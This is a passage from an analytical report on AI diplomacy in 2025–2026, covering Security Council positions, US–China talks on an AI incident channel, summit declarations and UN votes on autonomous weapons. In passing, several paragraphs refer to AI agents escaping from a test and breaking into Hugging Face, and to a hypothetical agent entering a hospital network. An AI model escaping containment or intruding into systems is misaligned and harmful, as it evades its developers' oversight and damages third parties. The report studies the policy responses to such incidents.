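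Repkin also objected to France's background paper for the meeting. He thought it counterproductive to discuss AI only as a risk, and he praised AI's reliability, safety and speed. In September 2025 another Russian deputy envoy, Dmitry Polyansky, had warned that unrestrained rivalry could threaten humanity's existence. Russia's tone therefore seems to have become less alarmed after the incidents, though we would expect the opposite if they had frightened the Russian government. However, the wording of two diplomats is weak evidence, and Repkin was responding to a French paper he considered one-sided.

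### Britain and France ask for more

Britain was alarmed before the incidents. In his 2025 speech to the Council, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, said that "superintelligence is on the horizon". He named "resilience" as the remedy, according to a United Nations summary. A country can build resilience by itself, without asking anything of AI developers.

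Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, went further on 6 July 2026, weeks before METR's report on the break-in. She warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting and called for global rules (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). Her successor, Miliband, told the Council in September that governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are open about it, and that countries would gain AI's great benefits only once regulation was in place. The British position had moved from resilience to regulation, but Cooper had taken much of that step before anyone had fully investigated the summer's main incident.

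France's statements changed the most. In 2025 its delegate called AI the major technological revolution of the century and said that countries must use it for peace and the common good. In 2026 Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that developers must not increase AI's abilities faster than people learn to understand, evaluate and control the risks. Taken literally, this would require a slowdown whenever safety research fell behind. He also urged countries to write rules together at the UN, strengthen oversight and create a global mechanism for governing AI.

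France had taken an interest in the Council's role for some time. It helped organise an informal meeting on AI in April 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 31 December it joined Slovenia, Denmark and Greece in a statement that AI fell within the Council's concerns. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that the statement took no position on how to govern AI, because states disagreed about whether the Council should have any role in governing it. Nine months later Barrot did take a position, perhaps partly because he was speaking for one country instead of four.

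### What a count of speeches can show

The Security Council has only 15 members, but leaders from across the UN speak at the General Debate each September. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches there in 2026, or about two thirds. In 2022, only five delegations raised it.

The increase shows that AI has become a normal subject for heads of government, but not that the incidents caused this. The earlier debate was in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the entire public boom in AI happened between the two debates. A count for September 2025 would be a much better baseline.

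Counting the leaders who mentioned AI also doesn't show what they wanted. A president who asks for more chips counts the same as one who asks for a ban on superintelligence. Trump is counted too, although he used his speech to reject "globalist" control. The UN found that questions of control, accountability and fair access stood out in the speeches.

### Which positions moved, and what else changed

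Several explanations compete with the incidents, and they differ by country.

| Government | What was new in September 2026 | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An explicit refusal to pause | Executives had begun asking for a slowdown |
| China | Little of substance | Nothing to explain |
| Russia | A less alarmed tone | Dislike of the French agenda; satisfaction with the Geneva report |
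| Britain | A link between regulation and AI's benefits | A new prime minister; alarm that predated the break-in |
| France | A call for common rules and a global mechanism | France chose the subject and chaired the meeting |

Other developments affected everyone. The hacking skills of Mythos, which Anthropic unveiled in the spring, worried officials before any agent broke into Hugging Face. In June, action by the American government took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). This could have alarmed foreign governments for a different reason, by showing how suddenly they could lose access to American AI. The UN's scientific panel, which had no members yet when the Council met in 2025, published an account of the break-in just as the 2026 General Assembly opened.

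A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of the new abilities that made them possible, because every government learned of both together. Agents able to coordinate an attack on a well-defended company would have worried some officials even if they had never escaped from a test.

The comparison is more useful as evidence against the claim that a frightening event will by itself move rivals towards an agreement. The incidents involved American companies, but the American government still refused global governance. China and Russia kept their demands for access and for consensus among states. The two governments that changed their positions had less to lose from rules on frontier developers, and neither announced a new limit on domestic companies at the September meeting.

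Guterres also changed what he asked for. At the November debate, he asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to verify risks, and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These requests were far more specific than his four priorities of 2025. He can propose them to the Council, but only its members can adopt them.

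## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and did worry bring it about?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. In 2024 they had endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither had accepted a limit on how capable its models may become. Worry about AI hacking probably put the subject back on the agenda in 2026, but much of what followed was due to improving trade relations, including when the two governments met and who represented them.

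### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society, a senior director of the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

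Geopolitechs suggests that Washington treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risks, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier talks on climate change had done. If so, China had a reason to attend whether or not it was alarmed about AI.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping went further in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In substance this bans a particular use of AI, which is the fourth step of commitment. But it is a statement, not a treaty, and neither side can check whether the other follows it. It also covers only the final decision, so AI may still process radar data or recommend targets. A president could order a launch because an AI system had mistaken something harmless for an attack.

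The statement required almost nothing new of Biden, who had imposed a similar rule on American agencies three weeks earlier, so it is weak evidence of how much he or Xi would have given up to reduce the danger. Still, in 2026 Asia Society counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American presidency changed hands in 2025.

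### How AI returned to the agenda

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed on a one-year trade truce. According to the Chinese account, Xi listed AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate, along with money laundering and infectious diseases. The two governments then held no official AI talks for almost a year.

Washington's interest in talks with China grew in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Mythos. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two governments were quietly exploring talks on an emergency channel. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes these discussions to "shared alarm" in both capitals over Mythos. It also quotes someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the Geneva dialogue. This person said the team had not seemed interested,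 but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

In Beijing the two presidents agreed to launch intergovernmental talks on AI governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, speaking on CNBC during the visit, named non-state actors as the danger. He expected Google and OpenAI to make leaps similar to Mythos, and the Treasury was helping the 11 largest American banks fix weaknesses in their software. He also said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead.

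Expectations for the first session were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that the two sides would probably try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

The session took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, represented the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence. China's commerce ministry later called the session the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent worked on the incident channel at the New York meetings, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S.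 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. Each government published its own list of results instead of a joint statement. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the list's passage on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

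| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
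| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two passages are so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated the wording together and then each used their own name for the technology. For now, the difference is mostly one of labels. But if a future American administration read "SI incidents" as covering only the most advanced models, the two countries might disagree about whether an accident with an ordinary military system required a warning, with China believing it did.

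Neither text names a danger. ABC News reported that Xi had called for human control of AI in his opening remarks, but China's own list of results doesn't include it. Xi may not have pressed for it, or the Americans may have declined to endorse it.

American statements confirm that there was no larger agreement. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). On the day the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. They also noted that US officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met. The presidents therefore approved something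 their officials had already prepared.

AI was one small part of a larger package. It is seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, after drug enforcement and before two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the two governments also agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and extended their trade truce by two months, and China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028.

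### How an incident channel would work

Neither government has published a procedure, but the necessary steps are fairly clear. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and enters the network of a Chinese hospital. The company has to notice and tell the American government. American officials have to decide that the event is serious enough to report, then send a message to an agreed office in China. Someone there has to receive it, judge whether to believe it, and pass it on to the people defending the network and to leaders who might otherwise consider retaliating.

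The two governments have not publicly specified most of these steps. Eight weeks after the summit, they had not said what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The threshold is difficult to set. If it is too low, officials will receive so many notices that they stop reading them, and if it is too high, they may first use the channel in the middle of a crisis. A threshold based on damage would miss an agent that escaped and harmed nobody, although that could be the most useful early warning of a loss of control. Both governments also have a reason to interpret any threshold narrowly, because each warning they send would reveal something to a rival about what a company's models can do.

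Staffing matters because a line is useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Treasury negotiated the AI channel but does not defend American networks or test frontier models, so another agency would probably have to supply the technical staff. According to China's list of summit results, the two militaries are also to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an AI system caused an incident between warships, officials would need to know which of the two lines to use.

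What happens after an alert may matter most. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. His example of crisis communication was the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow, which had a hotline from 1963.

An attacker might also send a warning saying that its intrusion was an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese officials think an intrusion is as likely to be an attack as an accident. If the Americans would send a warning after 90% of accidents and, as cover, after 30% of attacks, a warning raises the probability that the intrusion was an accident from 50% to 75%. If the warning also had to include technical details that would help China expel the agent, and the Americans would still send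 it after 90% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, it would raise the probability to about 95%.

Useful details may be sensitive, though. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and he warned that distrust could hinder even those. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, had a more ambitious idea. She told Reuters that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point, ThePrint reports. If officials compared notes on small incidents every month, they would have a much better idea of whom to believe during a large one.

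### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways to keep human judgment in command. He also said each country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models.

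The plan to discuss testing was new. Comparing how they test models would bring the two governments closer to shared tests, the third step of commitment, but each could still use different tests and release a model that failed them. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not mention testing, so it is unclear whether Bessent was describing an agreed agenda or only what the United States hoped to discuss.

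He also acknowledged the limits of cooperation, saying "we should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China". Much of the speech was about trade. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, describes passages on tariffs, soybeans, coal and two new boards for trade and investment.

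Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. At the APEC meeting, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

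A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also weaker, because a commander who approves a list of targets in the morning is "involved" in an attack that a drone carries out by itself that evening. Xinhua reported that Xi had called for human control but did not present this as an agreement, so the claim that the two sides agreed depends so far on Bessent's description. If both governments wrote the principle down and defined involvement, they would have a ban on particular uses of AI.

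It is less clear whether the exchange due in November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and by early December neither appears to have reported a session of specialists. The Korea Times had assumed in September that the "next exchange" meant the leaders' own meeting. If so, the governments kept to their timetable, but the specialists who would have to settle thresholds and testing methods did not get a separate session.

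Disputes over technology continued throughout. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the subjects the presidents left unresolved, and *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) called new American curbs on AI chips a test of the improved relationship. The presidents expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Preparations for that meeting do not appear to have produced any further agreement on AI.

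### Was it worry or trade?

If fear of AI led to these agreements, they should have come soon after frightening events, safety or security officials should have negotiated them, and the texts should name particular dangers. If improving trade relations led to them, they should have come at leaders' meetings, with trade officials in charge, and they should be vaguely worded and part of a package that included tariffs.

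| Sign | What happened | Which explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Officials explored a channel within weeks of Mythos; the presidents announced each step at a planned meeting | Both |
| Negotiators | Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng, within the trade consultations | Trade |
| Packaging | One item in a list with tariffs, coal and pandas | Trade |
| Dangers named | Only "risks and benefits" in the texts; non-state actors, misunderstandings and incidents in Bessent's remarks | Mostly trade |
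| Strength of the terms | No published threshold and no duty to act on a warning | Trade |

Far more of these signs point to trade than to worry, but some are weak evidence. Bessent's leadership of the AI talks fits either explanation. He runs trade talks with China, but he was also among the officials who treated Mythos as a national security emergency, and he was dealing with its consequences for American banks. The trade consultations were a working channel between the two governments after the Geneva one had lapsed, so even very worried officials might have used them. The presence of Greer and He Lifeng, neither of whom is responsible for AI safety, is better evidence for trade.

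The fact that the AI agreement was announced alongside other deals is even weaker evidence of whether worry brought it about. The same Chinese list of results includes cooperation against drug trafficking, and American worry about fentanyl is real. Leaders who meet for two days tend to announce everything at once, whatever their reasons for each item.

The vague terms are harder to explain if the two governments were badly frightened in May. They had four months before the September summit to define an incident, and there is no public sign that they did. They may have agreed on details in private, or found the problem harder than they expected.

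A comparison with the Busan meeting gives some support to the idea that fear led to the agreement. In October 2025, trade relations had already improved enough for a truce, but this alone did not lead to talks on AI, which was only listed among possible subjects for cooperation. Seven months later, with Mythos in the news, the presidents agreed to hold those talks. However, this compares only two meetings, and other things had changed between them, including the abilities of Chinese models and how soon American elections would be held.

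Mythos could explain why AI was on the agenda in Beijing, but not the timing of the visit, because Trump had already said in Busan that he would go to China in the spring. The officials who spoke of shared alarm may have wanted to make the summit look important. But they worked for a president who dismissed fears about AI, so admitting to alarm was slightly awkward for them, which makes their account somewhat more believable.

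Officials were discussing an emergency channel in May, and the presidents agreed to talks that month, so the July break-in at Hugging Face cannot have started the process. The break-in may have helped the proposal survive until September by providing a concrete example of what the channel would be for.

The record also does not show what effect fear would have if relations were not improving. The two countries held no AI talks in April 2025, when American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145%, but Mythos had not yet appeared. AI talks do not strictly require a trade deal, since the Geneva talks took place while Biden was restricting China's access to chips. But Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2023 to steady relations, which probably helped. A frightening incident during a trade war would be a much better test.

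What each side feared also matters. In June 2026, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 9 September, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported his warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Less than two weeks later, he was discussing AI with He Lifeng. The talks did not contradict his warnings, because an incident channel does not slow American companies down.

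Chinese officials seem to have been worried about American models in particular. Scott Singer told Reuters that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States sufficiently regulates its most advanced models. A government with that worry would want to hear quickly if an American model escaped, even if it was confident about its own. So worry probably helped bring China into the talks too, alongside its older interest in using such talks to stabilise relations.

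Fear of this kind can lead governments to set up a warning line without agreeing to a limit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes strong joint action very difficult. Bessent saw the American lead as the reason China and the United States were talking about AI at all, while Trump saw it as a reason not to add guardrails. A leading country can accept both conclusions, since talking risks little of its lead, while a cap might risk all of it. Bessent's reasoning implies that the talks would end if China caught up, which is when an American government might have most to gain from a limit that bound both sides.

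## Do the states that voice most concern vote and sign for limits?

Governments that warn loudly about AI do not reliably vote for limits on it or sign them. Their choices depend more on how much a limit would restrict their own armed forces or companies. Russia has told the UN that an unrestrained AI race could threaten humanity's existence, yet it votes every year against resolutions on autonomous weapons. Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it signed the September 2026 call for mandatory tests of frontier models, which its companies do not build.

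### Who signed the summit texts

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through misuse or a failure of control. The signatories, including the United States and China, promised little beyond more research and meetings.

Companies and governments signed separate texts at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its worst risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. This is a conditional limit, but it binds no government. In a ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards shared thresholds. China attended the summit but did not sign the statement.

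The Paris statement of February 2025 set no such thresholds. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China. Britain said it refused partly because the text did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The United States also refused, and Vice President Vance had just told the summit that he had not come to discuss safety. Counting signatures would miss the difference between these refusals. A year later, 88 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was mostly about spreading AI's benefits through voluntary schemes.

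A separate series of summits has dealt with the responsible use of AI by armed forces. About 60 governments endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023, and about as many endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments there were in a prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

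| Text | US | China | Russia | Britain | France | EU | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Talking |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared tests, as an aim |
| Paris statement (2025) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Talking |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Talking |
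| UN resolution creating the Panel and Dialogue (2025) | No vote | No vote | No vote | No vote | No vote | Cannot vote | Talking |
| UN vote appointing the Panel (2026) | Against | For | For | For | For | Cannot vote | Talking |
| Military AI, The Hague (2023) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Left to members | Talking |
| Military AI, Seoul (2024) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Left to members | A particular use (nuclear weapons) |
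| Military AI, A Coruña (2026) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Left to members | Talking |

None of these texts is a binding limit. The Seoul blueprint came closest, because the governments that endorsed it affirmed that people must stay in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, although Xi agreed to a similar statement with Biden two months later. He may have preferred a bargain between two leaders to a text written largely by American allies.

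A "no" in the table can also mean that a government had no chance to sign. Britain did not invite Russia to Bletchley. RAPSI reports that Russia's Alexander Repkin complained at the Security Council that Western states hold closed-door summits on military AI without inviting most developing countries. Being excluded from summits doesn't explain Russia's votes at the UN, where every state can take part.

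### The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025 without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments, first held in Geneva in July 2026. Their mandates exclude military AI.

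The United States let the resolution pass but voted against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

A vote for the Panel is very weak evidence of concern, because a government gives up nothing when experts write a report. The American vote against it is better evidence of the administration's attitude to the UN than of its views on AI, since the same administration agreed seven months later to discuss AI's risks with China.

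### Four years of votes on autonomous weapons

Limits on autonomous weapons are a harder test because they would bind a state's own armed forces. States negotiate these limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members and separate protocols for different weapons. Its members decide by consensus. Since 2023 the General Assembly has also passed a yearly resolution on autonomous weapons, by majority vote. The vote counts below are from the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

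| Year | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | Talks in New York open to all states | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | Completion of a draft, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
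| 2026 | A move to negotiations | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The 2023 count is from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The next two are from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The most recent is from Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The full Assembly voted similarly, passing the first two resolutions with 152 and 166 votes in favour (*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*) and the third by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

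Support has hardly changed as the resolutions have become more demanding, which suggests that most states vote sincerely. Russia has voted against all four resolutions. China abstained in 2023 and has not voted against one since. The United States voted in favour under Biden and against under Trump, but the 2025 resolution was also more demanding than earlier ones, so the change of president may not be the only reason.

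A separate resolution on military AI in general allows a better comparison. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported it in 2024 but opposed a similar text in November 2025, which the committee approved by 166 to 5. The text only encouraged states to discuss opportunities and dangers and arranged a three-day meeting. The American delegation repeated the objection to centralized global governance that Kratsios had made at the Security Council six weeks earlier. America's military position had not changed much in a year, and its objection concerned who governs AI, not how dangerous it is.

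The committee also approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. It called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that people keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it, and so did France when it reached the full Assembly. France and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control of their own nuclear weapons, but they apparently did not want other states to supervise a rule they said they already followed.

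### What the powers say about a treaty

The five powers explained their reasons more fully in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the convention's review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, includes all five statements.

Russia said that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States was more positive about the talks and wanted more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons, more meetings each year, and voluntary exchanges about what states already do.

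France was the most willing to go further. Its delegate said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that France would accept something else if others disagreed. Britain praised the experts' work and asked for a way forward with broad support, without saying whether it wanted a treaty. China spoke briefly and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

All five wanted to keep the subject within the convention, where each of them can block a decision. A government could prefer this forum because it wants a strong treaty that includes every major military power, or because it wants no treaty at all.

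### China's narrow definition

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not include their development in the ban. In a 2022 working paper, it described the "unacceptable" weapons by five features:

- they are lethal;
- no person intervenes or has control at any point while they carry out their task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
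- they kill and maim regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets;
- they learn by themselves and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

Suppose an army sends a drone to attack tanks in a valley. The drone finds, chooses and destroys them without human approval, but its operator can call it back by radio. China's ban would cover a machine that attacks everything it meets and cannot be recalled, but not this drone, which lacks at least the third and fourth features.

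Few commanders would want such a machine, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so China would give up almost nothing by accepting its own proposal. But the definition fits the danger Chinese officials describe when they talk about loss of control, since it covers only weapons that change themselves and that people cannot stop. The officials may sincerely fear those weapons and also want to keep all the others.

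### The Geneva report of September 2026

The convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. Every member had to agree, including the United States, Russia and China, so the report shows what limits the major military powers would accept together.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target in a way that results in loss of life, without intervention by its operator. This definition is much broader than China's and would cover the drone in the valley.

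The group's chair recorded in a United Nations transcript that only a system's capability matters, not what it was designed for. The definition excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets" that the personnel have chosen. A drone appears to fall outside the definition if a commander sends it after one particular column of tanks, but it falls inside if the commander tells it to attack any tank it finds.

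Two late changes to the definition could matter. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated". The final wording is "operating together", which Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! is looser. In a network where different sensors and computers can feed the same weapon, it may be impossible to say in advance which combination counts. The December draft also referred only to engaging a target, while the final definition adds a requirement about loss of life. The final definition might therefore exclude a weapon that can destroy radars but cannot kill anyone.

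The report requires control and human judgment to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. But Italy noted that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly", and Turkey stated for the record that these terms create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, an officer might meet the requirement by setting the area, duration and type of target beforehand.

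Earlier drafts were stricter. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) described a clause requiring the systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. American and Russian diplomats had "predictable" and "reliable" removed in about 15 hours of closed talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. They also removed a duty to consider ethics and a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The draft kept a weaker requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects.

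The verification clause might have constrained something the American armed forces were already doing. The Post reported that they used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If a person needed 15 minutes to check each target, a hypothetical figure, checking them all would take 250 hours of work, or 10 to 11 people working around the clock that day. A large military could supply that many people, so the objection was probably less about staff than about delay and accepting an outside rule.

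The report is not binding. It contains elements for a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", and Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the text only restates obligations a state already has. Reuters nevertheless described it as a significant step after more than a decade of talks, in *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026), published by Asharq Al-Awsat. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it did not fully reflect the experts' progress.

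Washington had lobbied for this outcome, and Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that it formally approached at least six countries to win support for its position on the draft. The administration rejects global governance of AI and could have ended the matter by blocking the report. It chose to shape the text instead, perhaps because a weak consensus in Geneva makes it harder for other states to write a strong treaty without the United States.

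### What the review conference decided

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold reports that seven states wanted to finish a year earlier.

The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Members instead gave the experts two years to draft "an international instrument" and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots, cited by Jurist, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

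The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted that members had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The two judgments are compatible because the experts may now write an actual instrument, but any member can still refuse to make it binding in 2028. By then, armies will have had two more years to buy and use the weapons.

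### Concern without limits, and limits without much concern

Russia and Turkey voice concern about AI but have both rejected limits. Putin mainly fears dependence on foreign AI, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not reduce, so Russia's refusal is unsurprising. Turkey is a more useful case because, within a few weeks, it accepted a demanding text on mandatory testing of frontier models and rejected another on a weapons treaty. Mandatory testing would mostly burden American and Chinese companies, while a weapons treaty could burden Turkish manufacturers.

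Some states also press for limits on weapons without having joined the main call about frontier AI. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in November, but only Ireland was among the September signatories. None of the seven is a major military power, so they would give up relatively little by accepting the protocol. They may also fear these weapons more than runaway AI.

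Among the five powers, France's votes and signatures most closely match its warnings. It signed every summit text in the table and was open to negotiating on autonomous weapons, but it voted against the resolution that dealt with its own nuclear forces. Britain has warned about superintelligence and signed all three texts on military AI, but it did not ask for a treaty in September. The Trump administration dismisses the danger, but it accepted the New Delhi declaration and the Geneva report, which it had helped weaken.

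These mismatches don't prove that any government is insincere. A government can be very worried about losing control of a future system but have little concern about a drone that hunts tanks. It can also strongly want a limit but refuse to be the only major military power bound by it. Still, if concern alone were enough to make governments accept limits, we would expect at least one of the five to have accepted a burdensome rule on its own weapons, and none has done so in these texts.

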